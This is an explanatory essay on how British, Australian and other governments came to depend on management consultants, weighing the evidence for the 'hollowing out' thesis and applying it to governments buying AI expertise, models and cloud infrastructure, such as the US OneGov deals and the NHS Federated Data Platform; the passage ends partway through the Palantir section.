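# Government reliance on consultants as a warning about dependence on AI companies

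## How governments came to rely on consultants

Management consultants sell advice to organisations, and governments are among their largest customers. In *The Big Con* (2023), the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that a government that keeps buying this help gradually loses the ability to do the work itself, so it has to buy more help. Mazzucato has since extended the argument to artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies hold most of the technical knowledge and own most of the infrastructure.

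The loss they describe is called hollowing out, in which a government loses in-house capability (the skills and working knowledge of its own staff) as work passes to suppliers. To judge whether this happens, it helps to know how much governments depend on consultants and how that dependence developed. In Britain, the public sector provides between a fifth and a quarter of consultancies' income, according to *Government spending on consulting grows to record £3.7 billion* (2026), an article on the trade site Consultancy.uk. More exact figures are hard to establish, even for the officials who pay the bills.

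### What counts as consultancy

Part of the trouble is that consulting firms do many kinds of work, and people tend to call all of it consultancy. The Cabinet Office, which sets the British government's rules for buying outside help, uses four categories. The National Audit Office (NAO), Parliament's spending watchdog, set them out in *Lessons learned* (2025).

| | Consultancy | Professional services | Outsourcing (managed services) | Temporary staff (contingent labour) |
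|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the government buys | Advice on options, or on carrying them out | Services that are not mostly advice | All or part of a business process | Contractors and agency workers |
| Limited in time? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Do the workers sit inside the client's staff structure? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Part of everyday work? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Example | Help with a policy or a digital overhaul | Routine legal advice, training | Customer service, IT support | Extra hands when a department is short of staff |

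Consulting and outsourcing differ in what happens when the supplier stops. A consultant who advises a tax office on redesigning its call centre delivers a plan and leaves, and in principle the office's own staff carry on. A company that runs the call centre under an outsourcing contract cannot leave until somebody else takes over the phones. An agency worker who answers those phones counts as temporary staff, and a solicitor who handles the office's routine legal business supplies professional services.

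In practice, a single contract often combines advice, services and temporary staff, because departments now often hire one firm to design, manage and deliver a programme. The Home Office told the NAO that its highest-value consultancy engagement was a £51 million mobile communications programme, which included services not traditionally called consultancy. Finance staff then have to decide how much of the bill was for advice. In *Oral evidence* (2025) to the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines public spending, the Treasury official Rebecca Molyneux described a large Ministry of Defence contract that was mostly for professional services, but which the ministry had entered in the Treasury's system mainly as consultancy.

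### From the Bank of England to the pandemic

British ministers were already hiring management consultants in the 1960s. In the best-remembered commission of that decade, the Bank of England asked McKinsey, an American firm, to review its organisation in 1968, and critics protested that so British an institution had gone abroad for advice. In the same year the Fulton Committee, an official inquiry into the civil service, complained that generalists ran the service and that too few of them were skilled managers. Both events reflected doubts about management in a state that administered far more than it had before the war, and consulting firms sold the expertise it seemed to lack. But the civil service still did most of its work itself and hired consultants only occasionally.

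The reforms of the 1980s did more to make hiring consultants routine. Academics later called these reforms New Public Management. They were meant to make public bodies run more like businesses: set measurable targets, hold managers to a budget, separate the body that pays for a service from the body that provides it, and make providers compete. Margaret Thatcher's governments required local councils to put services such as refuse collection out to tender, and moved much of the civil service's executive work into semi-independent agencies.

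Consultants gained from these reforms in two ways. They sold knowledge of business methods, which few civil servants had. The reforms also created new work. A department that used to clean its own offices and now puts the cleaning out to tender has to write a specification, compare bids and check the results. If nobody on the staff knows how to do that, the department will pay someone who does.

The centre-left governments of the 1990s kept most of these arrangements. Bill Clinton in the United States and Tony Blair in Britain presented their politics as a "Third Way" between state provision and the free market. The accompanying slogan, that government should steer and not row, came from David Osborne and Ted Gaebler's *Reinventing Government* (1992). Officials would decide what should be done, and companies, charities or arm's-length bodies would do it. The idea appealed because patients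 care whether a hospital gets built and hardly at all who employs the builders. Mazzucato and Collington reply that people learn to direct work by doing it, though that claim needs its own evidence.

In 2010, as part of its austerity programme, a new coalition government put central controls on any consultancy request worth £20,000 or more, or lasting nine months. It also froze civil service hiring and capped pay rises at 1% a year, which made it harder to employ people who might have replaced the consultants. Spending on consultants and temporary staff fell from its 2009–10 peak under the controls, but was rising again by 2016, according to Wired-Gov's *Government must bridge skills gap to cut staffing costs* (2016), a notice of the Public Accounts Committee's findings. Departments' spending on temporary staff had risen by as much as 90% since 2011–12, although specialists hired this way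 often cost twice as much as permanent employees. The National Health Service (NHS) roughly doubled its spending on consultants, from £313 million in 2010 to £640 million in 2014, during a large reorganisation.

The UK government hired more consultants to prepare for leaving the European Union, and then again during the COVID-19 pandemic. Departments told the National Audit Office in 2025 that pay limits and intermittent hiring restrictions still kept them from recruiting skilled staff, and that they sometimes filled the gaps with consultants. Both departments and consultants acknowledged that consultants add less value when they only provide extra staff in busy periods.

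On that account, governments' own decisions about pay and headcount caused some of the weakness that consultants are paid to fix, and governments hired consultants afterwards. Consultants were therefore not the only cause of that weakness.

### Australia after the PwC leak

A scandal forced Australia to confront its reliance on consultants. In January 2023 the public learned that Peter Collins, a tax partner at the accounting and consulting firm PwC, had shared confidential information about planned laws against tax avoidance by multinationals. The Treasury had consulted him on those laws under signed confidentiality agreements. His colleagues used what he told them to win business from companies that the laws would affect. A Senate committee released the firm's emails that May, the Treasury referred the matter to the federal police, and PwC sold its government consulting business for one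 Australian dollar.

The leak exposed a conflict of interest, which is a different problem from hollowing out because it could happen even to a government with excellent tax officials of its own. The Australian government's Audit of Employment, also published in May 2023, is better evidence of dependence. It put federal spending on external labour at A$20.8 billion in 2021–22, the equivalent of nearly 54,000 full-time workers. That total includes contractors, agency staff and outsourced services as well as consultants.

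Later in 2023 the Australian Public Service issued a Strategic Commissioning Framework to "wind back excessive outsourcing". It gives examples of core work that only public servants may do, and a department that uses consultants for core work must build its own staff's knowledge at the same time. The National Audit Office credits the framework with an increase in civil servants. In 2024 the service had 18,747 more permanent staff than a year earlier and 2,285 fewer temporary ones. These changes are consistent with bringing work back in-house, but the figures cover staff of every kind, one year after the framework appeared, and don't measure how much former consultancy work the new employees took over.

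Australia also opened an in-house consulting unit in 2023, reportedly with 32 staff. Germany's state-owned equivalent has more than 900. In France, a similar agency and a central unit for buying consultancy helped cut the state's consultancy spending by €191 million between 2021 and 2023.

### What Britain spends and has promised to save

Britain's in-house consulting unit, the Government Consulting Hub, opened in May 2021, grew to between 70 and 100 staff, and charged departments for its work at cost. The Cabinet Office closed it in January 2023 to reduce the number of civil servants. Catherine Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary (its most senior official), told the Public Accounts Committee that the hub had saved about £4 million compared with the price of consultants.

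In the same year the government withdrew the central controls on consultancy to spare departments the paperwork. Cabinet Office checks now apply only to contracts of any type above £20 million, and departments otherwise oversee their own contracts. Little was not sorry to lose the old system. She said requests had reached central officials so late that they had to approve nearly all of them.

The Treasury estimates that central government spent £1.36 billion on consultants in 2022–23. The NAO compared this estimate with three other sources that officials use, and the sources differ on both the amount spent and the trend.

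| Source (£ billion, not adjusted for inflation) | 2017–18 | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments' annual reports | 0.94 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| Departments' returns to the Treasury | 1.33 | 1.57 | 1.36 |
| Oxygen Finance, from published invoices | 1.49 | 2.26 | 1.68 |
| Jaggaer, from internal purchasing systems | 1.40 | 2.61 | 2.23 |

Over the five years, spending on consultants rose by 2% according to the Treasury's returns, 43% according to the annual reports and 59% according to Jaggaer's data. People can therefore cite official or semi-official figures to argue either that reliance on consultants has grown sharply or that it has barely changed.

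The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised to cut spending on consultants. The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told Parliament that month that she would stop all non-essential consultancy, save £550 million in 2024–25 and then halve consultancy spending. In November the Cabinet Office raised the expected saving to £1.2 billion by 2026. That figure must cover more than one year, since £1.2 billion is nine-tenths of the yearly spending in the annual reports. Ministers now had to approve any consultancy contract above £600,000 or longer than nine months, and a department's permanent secretary had to approve any above £100,000 or longer than three months.

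The Public Accounts Committee doubted the government's plan to halve consultancy spending. *Government's use of external consultants* (2026), the committee's report of 11 March 2026, argued that a government with no accurate figure for its spending cannot set a meaningful target for reducing it. Markson (2026) reported in *MPs express doubts over plan to halve consultancy spend* that the committee also thought a department could meet the target without saving anything, by relabelling consultancy as some other service.

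Officials had tried to answer both points at the hearing in December 2025. Little said she was halving a figure of £1.3 billion, taken from the annual reports, and Molyneux called those reports the audited measure of government spending, which is only partly right. Siân Jones, a director at the NAO, explained that the consultancy figure sits in the front part of each report, which gets less assurance from auditors than the accounts behind it, and the NAO's own study describes the figure as unaudited. Molyneux had a better reply on relabelling. Departments were also forecasting falls in professional services and temporary staff, and large-scale relabelling would have pushed those categories up. But these were forecasts, and some departments had told the NAO that changes in definition alone had raised their reported spending from one year to the next.

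The government replied in spring 2026. HM Treasury accepted all five of the committee's recommendations but conceded little, saying there was "some anecdotal evidence of issues rather than systemic non-compliance". The Cabinet Office asked the government's internal auditors to check whether 15 organisations with large consultancy bills were following the definitions and controls, and promised the results in the autumn.

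*Why Labour can't kick Whitehall's consultancy habit* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that a government spokesperson separately told the newspaper *City AM* in September that savings were above £600 million and that spending in 2024–25 was at a five-year low. In the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Chris Ward had described the earlier figure of £550 million as a reduction "compared to previous plans". By that measure, a department that planned to spend £100 million and spent £60 million has saved £40 million, even if it spent £50 million the year before. If the £600 million figure uses the same comparison, it does not show how far spending fell from one year to the next.

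Ward-Brennan contrasted the claim with a figure from Tussell, a company that analyses public contracts and invoices, which put spending on management consultancy at a record £3.7 billion in 2024–25. This differs from the government's figure mostly because Tussell counts the whole public sector, including local councils and the NHS, while the government's target covers only central government. Central government accounts for £1.9 billion of Tussell's total.

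The rest of the difference comes from method. Molyneux told the committee that Tussell relies on the industry codes companies choose when they register, so it classifies the firm rather than the job. Training run by a company registered as a management consultancy therefore counts as consultancy. Little gave the civil service's own learning contract as an example, and thought that outside estimates generally run too high for this reason. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Big Four scoop £1.5bn in government contracts*, reported that the four largest accounting firms had won £1.5 billion of public contracts by October 2026, up on the year before. That total needs similar caution because it counts awards, which departments may pay out over several years and for many kinds of work.

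Scope and method explain why Tussell's total is higher, but not why its central government figure rose by more than £150 million in Labour's first year while the government was announcing a fall. Both could be true if departments bought less advice but more of other services from the same firms. Bloomberg Law's *UK Government Consulting Expenses Decline Amid Spending Cuts* (2025) reports that Tussell counted 18% fewer new consulting contracts that year, so payments on older contracts may also have kept the figure up. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office sent MPs each department's spending with its ten largest suppliers of consultancy, professional services and temporary staff, and the Public Accounts Committee published the letters in September. Figures by supplier across all three categories, collected over a few years, would show whether departments have given consulting firms less work or only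 relabelled it.

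## Whether buying advice destroys the ability to do the work

Even an accurate bill for consultancy would not show whether the departments that paid it had lost any ability. A ministry can spend heavily on advice and learn from it, or spend little and depend entirely on the one firm that understands its computer system. Mazzucato and Collington make a causal claim, that buying the help brings about the loss, and they reach it in steps:

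1. Organisations learn to do things by doing them.
2. When consultants do the work, the client's own staff do not learn it.
3. Consulting firms price their first contracts low to get in, and repeat contracts follow.
4. Consultants earn more than the value they add, and lose little if the work goes badly.
5. Each contract therefore leaves the client less capable, and readier to hire consultants again.

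The "con" of the title is a confidence trick in which firms create an impression of value and charge for it. In *Consultants and the crisis of capitalism*, published in Social Europe, the two economists blame the industry's business model more than they blame a few bad firms. They concede that consultants may not be wholly responsible for the public sector's weakening, but think the industry thrives on it.

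One of the book's cases is Puerto Rico, which Radanović retells in a review for the London School of Economics. The island was close to bankruptcy in 2016, and the US government set up a board to oversee its finances. The board didn't want to look like a parallel government, so it avoided hiring a large staff and brought in consultants. McKinsey worked on privatising public enterprises, cutting spending, reforming healthcare and restructuring the debt. After Hurricane Maria struck in 2017, it also worked on the recovery, where, by the book's account, recent business graduates led the project and applied a standard formula. Meanwhile, McKinsey owned $20 million of Puerto Rico's bonds, so it stood to profit from the debt its consultants were helping to restructure.

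The bonds, like the PwC leak in Australia, are evidence of a conflict of interest. The case is weaker evidence of lost skills than it looks. The board was new and had no skills to lose, so at most it failed to acquire them because consultants were there from the start. To show a decline, one would have to compare what the island's own officials could do before 2016 with what they could do afterwards.

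### Who learns from the work

Hardly anyone disputes that people learn by doing. An official who has led three overhauls of a tax system knows which warnings to worry about, and could not put all of that knowledge in a manual. Mazzucato and Collington quote a Conservative peer who complained in 2020 that reliance on consultants was "infantilising" the civil service, because outsiders got the most challenging work.

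When consultants do the work, staff may still learn by working beside them, which is what contracts mean by knowledge transfer. The National Audit Office found that consultants and civil servants increasingly work in blended teams. The Health and Safety Executive, for instance, lacked the people and skills to set up a new Building Safety Regulator, so it used a blended team, and it told the auditors that this had gone very well.

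But the NAO also heard that officials often don't raise the subject of learning until a project is ending, when both sides are thinking about the next problem and shorten or skip the handover. Staff turnover, vague contracts and consultants' wish to protect their intellectual property also make learning harder. The NAO asked officials to explain a past success with consultants, and of the 44 who answered, 18 mentioned a clear scope and only 9 mentioned the transfer of skills. This evidence fits the book's claim, but it comes from interviews and a small survey, and nobody tested what the civil servants could do before and after the projects.

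Some skills are so specialised and so rarely needed that a department would waste money by employing someone permanently. Staff whom consultants relieve of one job also presumably learn something from the job they do instead. The argument that buying advice destroys ability is strongest where a department keeps buying the same skill for ongoing work. The NAO warns departments against this, but it also found that their data are too inconsistent to show which gaps they repeatedly hire consultants to fill.

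### Why one contract leads to another

Consulting firms mostly charge for their people's time, so they have a strong incentive to seek more work from existing clients. In *Review*, Morris (2023), an Oxford scholar of professional firms, reports the book's claim that firms do this by underpricing a first project, building connections with decision-makers, and encouraging the belief that they know more than the client's staff.

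Morris adds an explanation that the book does not spell out. Clients find advice hard to judge even after they receive it, and those who know least find it hardest. A department that has lost its engineers cannot tell a good engineering report from a bad one, and may well ask the firm that wrote the first report to write the second. The NAO wants each department to be an "intelligent client" that knows enough to specify, check and, if need be, replace what it buys.

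Economists and management scholars use the term "demand inflation" for consultancy that creates more consultancy, beyond what the client needs. In *The management consultancy effect*, Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of data from the NHS in England and found that using consultants was associated with demand inflation and lower efficiency. Their summary for PolicyBristol, part of the University of Bristol, calls previous hiring a key predictor of what NHS bodies later spend on consultants.

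These clients came back without becoming more efficient, which makes it less likely that they returned because they were satisfied. Lasting need is harder to rule out. A large teaching hospital with old buildings and a complicated budget may want advice every year, and its past spending would then predict its future spending even if no consultant had ever persuaded it to buy more.

Private companies seem to stop relying on consultants more easily than governments do. *What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) traces every client of ten large strategy consultancies through Belgian value-added tax records from 2002 to 2023, which list what each company sells to each other company. Among companies that had suddenly started spending heavily on these consultancies, fewer than 40% were still buying a year later, and about 20% the year after that. If one contract regularly led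 to the next, the share still buying should not fall so fast. However, the paper excludes government bodies and mostly state-owned companies, and it notes that the few clients with persistent consulting relationships were extremely large and often quasi-public.

### Whether consultants are worth their fees

The book's example of who bears the risk is a university hospital in Stockholm. In 2010, planners expected it to cost €1.4 billion and to be ready in 2015. The city chose a partnership with private companies, with PwC and EY as advisers, and representatives of the builder, Skanska, said this would move risk from taxpayers to the private sector. The budget left out vital equipment. The hospital opened in 2018, about €1 billion over the estimate, and more consultants earned fees along the way. The public kept much of the risk. But large hospitals also run late and over budget without consultants,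 so we can't tell from one case how much of the overrun the advisers caused.

The Management Consultancies Association, which represents the industry in Britain, has claimed that clients can expect £6 back for every £1 they spend on fees. The Ministry of Defence told the NAO that one engagement had returned 70 times its cost. The ministry based this figure on the efficiency gains that the engagement had identified, but savings are easier to identify than to achieve.

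*The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency* (2019), by Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, provides a more independent estimate. It covers between 120 and 128 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run NHS hospitals, from 2009–10 to 2012–13. It has 495 observations, each for one trust in one year. Its main measure is an index that compares a trust's costs with the national average for the same mix of treatments. A score of 110 means the trust's costs are 10% above that average.

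Trusts that spent more on consultants had higher costs, even after the researchers allowed for size, teaching status, number of sites and local prices. Each extra £100,000 of consulting was associated with a rise of about 0.1 point on the index, a loss the researchers put at roughly £880 and described as not large.

That £880 appears to be too small by a factor of a thousand. A rise of 0.1 point means costs are about 0.1% higher, and an average trust in the sample spent around £300 million a year, so the loss should be nearer £300,000. The second measure, total spending per bed, also implies a much larger loss. The tables record money in thousands of pounds, so the estimate works out at £1,170 per bed for each £100,000 of consulting, or about £880,000 for an average trust with 751 beds.

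The size of the estimated effect makes it harder to believe. Bad advice can cost more than its fee, but an average loss of £3 to £9 for every £1 spent on advice, across nearly all the acute hospital trusts in England, suggests that something besides the advice was raising costs.

One possible explanation is reverse causation, in which a hospital hires consultants because its costs are already out of control. Kirkpatrick and colleagues checked for this in three ways. They controlled for each trust's efficiency in the previous year. They replaced current consulting spending with the previous year's and still found a link, though it was weaker for spending per bed. They also tested whether poor efficiency predicted hiring consultants and found no significant relationship.

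These checks make reverse causation less likely, but another factor could still have raised both consulting spending and costs. The consulting figures include advice on private finance deals, under which a company builds a hospital and the trust pays for it over decades. A trust that signed such a deal could pay advisers first and carry higher building costs afterwards, however good the advice was. The researchers thought they were unlikely to have missed such a factor, because their model explained about 91% of the variation in the cost index. But the model includes the previous year's index, and a hospital's costs change slowly, so it would explain most of the variation even if it missed something important. The safest conclusion is that consultants brought no visible gain in efficiency. The researchers also found no significant link between consulting spending and patients' experience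 of their care.

The Belgian results are more favourable to consultants. Bijnens and colleagues compared 296 companies that had begun a major consulting project with a weighted mix of companies that never hired the ten consultancies, chosen so that the two groups had moved in step beforehand. Over the following five years:

| Outcome at client companies | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Value added per worker | +3.6% |
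| Average wages | +2.7% |
| Employment | about −2.5% (not statistically significant) |

They found no clear effect on profits and no fall in workers' share of the value produced, which counts against the suspicion that consultants mainly shift money from staff to owners. The productivity gain also grew over time, although most of the consultants had long gone, so the companies must have kept something useful, perhaps a better way of organising the work. This is evidence against the view that clients never learn from consultants.

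These companies chose whether and when to hire consultants, and the economists say their estimates may partly reflect those choices. A board that hires a strategy firm has often already decided to change something. The study also leaves out the Big Four accounting firms, which do a great deal of government work.

The same advice may help a ministry less than it helps a company. A company sees fairly soon whether revenue per worker has risen, and its owners lose money if they keep paying for useless reports. A ministry has no such measure for most of what it does. Its officials may also hire consultants because a pay cap stops them from recruiting staff, or because a minister wants an outside firm to endorse an unpopular decision.

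In the NAO's 2025 survey of British government teams that hire consultants, 86% of respondents called the consultants' contribution valuable, and 40% called it extremely valuable. Only 48 people answered that question, three-quarters of them in commercial jobs. They know the work at first hand, but they were also partly judging their own purchases, and the survey had no question about whether their departments could now manage without the help.

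### Whether managers disappear

If consultants hollow out an organisation, one visible sign should be that it employs fewer managers as its spending on consultants rises. Researchers call this the substitution effect. *Beyond hollowing out* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2023) tested for it with 641 observations from English hospital trusts, about 125 trusts a year from 2008–09 to 2013–14. Average spending on consultants nearly tripled in that time, so the trusts bought plenty of consulting that could have had an effect.

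They found no significant substitution effect and concluded that consultancy does not hollow out management, but their figures don't support so strong a conclusion. They estimate that doubling a trust's consulting spending lowers managers' share of its staff by about 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 2.7 points to a rise of about 1.4. Managers made up only 2.2% of staff to begin with, so the data are consistent with either no effect or a very large one. The test also compares spending and managers in the same year, though hollowing out would probably take several years.

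Even a more precise test of this kind would miss Mazzucato and Collington's main worry. Suppose an average trust keeps all of its roughly 90 managers, but consultants now write its plans while the managers book the meetings and pass on the slides. The trust has lost the ability to plan without losing a single manager. Kirkpatrick and colleagues counted managers and did not measure what they could do. At most, then, their study is evidence against the version of hollowing out in which jobs disappear. It did not test whether the managers who remain stop learning to do the work.

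Trusts with more managers relative to their size spent more on consultants. This result passes only a lenient statistical test in the main model, though it is stronger in another. The researchers attribute it to managers being the customers, since consultants give them extra staff, support in arguments with senior doctors, and someone to blame for hard decisions. If so, the book's account of a state weakened by consultants leaves out the officials who wanted them.

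The other result concerns managers who do the kind of work consultants do, such as planning, analysis and running change projects, but inside the hospital. They made up about 16% of managers. Where their share was higher, trusts spent less on outside consultants, and this result passes a strict test. Perhaps these managers could do the work themselves, but the researchers also suggest that the managers may see consultants as rivals and keep them out. In that case, some of the saving may come from turning away help the hospital could have used.

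### The reviewers and the remedies

Reviewers mostly liked the book but criticised its evidence and its vagueness. Morris called it deliberately polemical and thought it selected evidence to drive its argument. He wanted to hear about projects that had left a government more capable, since those would show what a good contract looks like. Mehdi Boussebaa, in the *Journal of International Business Studies*, pointed out that the book makes claims about the whole world but relies mainly on evidence from English-speaking countries. Timothy Slaper, in *Economic Development Quarterly*, accepted much of the case against consultants but found the idea of public value poorly defined. Showing that consultants earn more than they add requires a measure of what they add, and the book criticises the usual one, efficiency, without settling on another. Nathan Akehurst, in *Jacobin*, found the recommendations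 unclear for much the same reason.

Mazzucato and Collington propose three remedies. Consultancies should declare their conflicts of interest, governments should evaluate the results of contracts properly, and the public sector should rebuild its own capability.

Disclosure is the simplest remedy. It would have revealed McKinsey's Puerto Rican bonds from the start, but it would not have taught anyone in Puerto Rico how to restructure debt. Better evaluation would include checking whether the client's staff had learned anything. Australia and France already require a knowledge transfer clause in every consultancy contract. The NAO lists this as good practice but gives no evidence on how much officials have learned from it.

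Rebuilding capability has the best statistical support, because the hospitals with more in-house planners and analysts bought less advice. One way to do it is to set up an in-house consulting unit, which the book recommends, although Britain closed its own after less than two years. Departments would also have to pay specialists enough to keep them. The British government has started with people who have digital skills, through a separate pay framework that lets departments offer them more than before.

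## What governments hand over when they buy AI

Governments once employed the kind of specialists they now struggle to recruit. *The political economy of digital government* (Margetts and Dunleavy, 2024) describes civil departments in Britain and the United States as leaders in large-scale computing into the 1960s. From the 1980s these governments outsourced their computing, sometimes a whole IT department at a time. This is the closest precedent for buying AI.

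### The precedent of government computing

*Digital Era Governance* (Dunleavy, Margetts and colleagues, 2008; first published 2006) compares government IT in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands and Japan. According to an earlier paper from the project, *Government IT Performance and the Power of the IT Industry* (2004), the researchers rated suppliers' power by the pattern of contracts, the dominance of the largest firms, and how much expertise the government had kept. They rated performance by how often projects failed disastrously, whether prices were competitive, and how modern the systems were compared with those of private companies.

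Government IT performed worse where suppliers had more power. Craig Berry notes in one of the reviews collected in *Journal Reviews of Digital Era Governance* (2007) that the Netherlands performed best and Britain worst. In Britain, a very small number of firms dominated the market, and New Public Management reforms had weakened the government's own capacity.

The sample is small, at seven countries, and the same researchers judged both suppliers' power and the results. Their measure of power also combines lost expertise with weak competition, so it can't show which caused the poor results. The US case suggests that competition may make up for some lost expertise. In-house skills weakened there too, but federal contracting law kept competition much stronger than in Britain, and the book ranks the US among the better performers.

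In 2004, HMRC, the British tax authority, signed the largest of the British contracts, a £10 billion deal with Capgemini and Fujitsu called Aspire. It took up 84% of HMRC's technology spending. When HMRC wanted to take services back, Capgemini at one point agreed to hand some over only if HMRC extended its contract for others. In 2022, eight years after HMRC announced that it would replace Aspire, Capgemini won another £235 million to maintain the old technology.

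Long contracts also slowed the move to online services, though suppliers were not the only cause. In 2009 the Department for Work and Pensions handled 0.5% of its dealings with the public online, although more than half of its users had broadband. LSE's *Improving digital era public management in UK central government* attributes this partly to the department's own assumption that pensioners and jobseekers were not online.

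The dependence was partly reversible. A new Government Digital Service, which grew to 800 staff, helped departments do more of the work themselves, and the ten largest suppliers' share of the market fell from 53% in 2013 to 39% in 2015. Then the Treasury and the big spending departments objected to the service's growth, and the government scaled it down.

A government that buys AI may be buying expertise, models or computing infrastructure. Expertise means people who can build AI systems and judge whether they work. A model is a trained program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and governments usually use it through the supplier's service. Computing infrastructure means the data centres and cloud services that run the models and store the data. A government can depend on suppliers for one of these and not the others, and each kind of dependence is hard to end for different reasons.

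### Expertise

As with consultancy, the people who do the work learn from it. The supplier's engineers find out why an AI system makes mistakes and how to correct them, while the department's staff see only the results and may have to rely on the supplier to tell them how well the system works.

The Post Office's experience with much simpler software shows how badly this can go. From 1999 its branches used Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that wrongly showed money missing, and some 900 branch managers were prosecuted as a result. Margetts and Dunleavy report that Fujitsu later admitted withholding evidence of known errors, and that the Post Office's managers had no reliable accounts of their own to compare with Horizon's. A client with its own engineers has a better chance of noticing faults that a supplier hides, though even an expert client can be deceived.

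Britain spends about £14 billion a year with technology suppliers. In June 2025 the Public Accounts Committee found that only 15 of the 6,000 people in the government's commercial network managed those suppliers full time (Markson, 2025, *Government 'lacks capability' to address longstanding digital procurement issues*). That is more than £900 million of spending per person. Andrew Forzani, the government's chief commercial officer, told the committee that his priority was to raise the digital experience of all 6,000. The 15 are buyers, so the number doesn't show how many civil servants could build or test an AI system.

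The £14 billion is a third-party estimate, because the government keeps no central record of this spending, according to Computer Weekly's *Whitehall fails to recognise digital procurement challenge, says PAC*. The publisher's summary of Dunleavy and colleagues' book gave the same figure for public sector IT in the 2000s, so the estimate is a poor guide to how fast spending has grown.

Public bodies often buy AI without competition, which matters if competition can make up for missing expertise. *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026), by the campaign group Good Law Project, reports that more than 280 AI contracts signed since Labour took office in 2024, worth over £500 million in total, involved no competitive process. The count uses data from Sell to State, a procurement intelligence firm.

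The law did not require a tender for 60% of the contracts in the data, so much of the count reflects permissive rules rather than officials evading them. The count also leaves out long-term agreements with pre-approved suppliers and contracts whose descriptions lack words such as "AI" or "ChatGPT". Some of the money it does include has little to do with AI. Under the largest contract in the data, which the Cabinet Office gave to KPMG and Ernst & Young (EY) in October 2026, the consultancies will train civil servants in leadership and management as well as in digital skills and AI.

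### Models

Even a tool that civil servants build themselves may depend on a supplier's model. The British government's AI team built Consult to sort the public's responses to consultations, but the tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*. Officials call their partnerships with AI suppliers "collaborations" rather than "procurement" because they mean to develop the tools further. Although the government keeps staff who can build the program, OpenAI sets the model's price and decides how long to offer it.

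Officials could probably move Consult to another company's model without rebuilding it, but they would have to check again that it sorts responses accurately, because two models can produce different results from the same instructions. Staff who use a chatbot for ordinary office work save instructions that work well with it, connect it to their files and write procedures around it. If the department switches to another chatbot, they have to redo all of that.

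The US government has bought AI tools on a large scale at almost no initial cost. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, negotiates shared deals under a programme called OneGov. In August 2025, it announced that OpenAI would offer ChatGPT to each agency for $1 (GSA, 2025), and two weeks later it announced a deal with Google at $0.47 per agency. Anthropic also offered its chatbot, Claude, for $1. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people.

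Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement specialist at George Washington University, warned that low prices would lead agencies to lose their bargaining power later. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), she distinguishes technical lock-in, where data or software can't be moved, from behavioural lock-in, where people stay because switching is a nuisance. She said she would weep if she had to delete her Claude account, with all her projects in it. Withdrawing a tool may not stop people using AI at work. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

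The introductory deals came up for renewal in autumn 2026. GSA's *Buy SI*, its online price list, gave these terms in late November:

| Supplier | Introductory price | Current terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |

Google has extended its original offer a second time, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic now charge for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Suppose an agency's staff use $2 million of ChatGPT a year at list prices. The agency paid $1 under the first deal. It now pays $1 million, and will pay $2 million if its staff double their use. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits because costs can grow quickly.

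This pricing looks like the low first price that Mazzucato and Collington describe in consulting, but the renewal terms allow agencies to leave. GSA says the OpenAI agreement has no minimum order and no spending commitment. Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a long purchase. OpenAI said the first deals helped agencies plan for continued use.

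Tillipman predicted that agencies' leverage "will not survive renewal". A discount of 40% or 50% suggests that some of it survived, though we can't be sure without knowing what a private customer of similar size pays. A better test will come when the discounts end, after agencies have had more than three years to build their work around these products.

GSA also says its AI deals have saved $1.4 billion. If it measured this against list prices, the total includes savings on tools that agencies would never have bought at full price. British ministers' claims about consultancy savings have a similar weakness, since they compare spending with what departments had planned to spend.

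### Computing infrastructure

Leaving a cloud company usually takes more work than changing chatbots. A department moves its records into the company's data centres and then writes software that relies on the company's own database and security tools. To leave, it has to copy the records, rewrite the software, retrain its staff, and pay for both systems until it trusts the new one.

The sums are also larger. On 1 December 2023, Amazon's cloud business started three-year contracts with HMRC, the Department for Work and Pensions and the Home Office, worth nearly £894 million in total. AI gives governments another reason to stay with their cloud provider, because a model is easiest to use where the data is already stored. US agencies, for instance, can buy ChatGPT through cloud companies' online marketplaces, so an agency's choice of cloud may influence its choice of model.

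Yet the cloud also brought some skills back into government. The old suppliers would take over everything, but a cloud customer has to know which services it needs and how to fit them together. Margetts and Dunleavy found that departments rebuilt some of their expertise to do this, and that AI had a similar effect. They also argue that governments replaced part of their reliance on the old suppliers with a new reliance on Silicon Valley. They drew partly on interviews with more than 45 officials, technology leaders and politicians, which are good evidence of how attitudes changed but don't measure how much harder it has become to leave a supplier.

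A government can at least avoid relying on one cloud company. The US Defense Department spent years in disputes over a single huge cloud contract, and in 2022 divided the work among Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. That lets it choose among the four for new projects, although moving an existing system from one to another would still be expensive.

### Palantir and the NHS

The American data company Palantir provides a recent example of how these costs build up. It runs the NHS Federated Data Platform, which connects information that English hospitals hold in different places and formats, so that staff can schedule appointments or assess demand. In November 2023 NHS England awarded the work, worth up to £330 million over seven years, to a group of companies led by Palantir. NHS England committed to only the first three years, starting in March 2024, according to the House of Commons Library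 briefing *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026).

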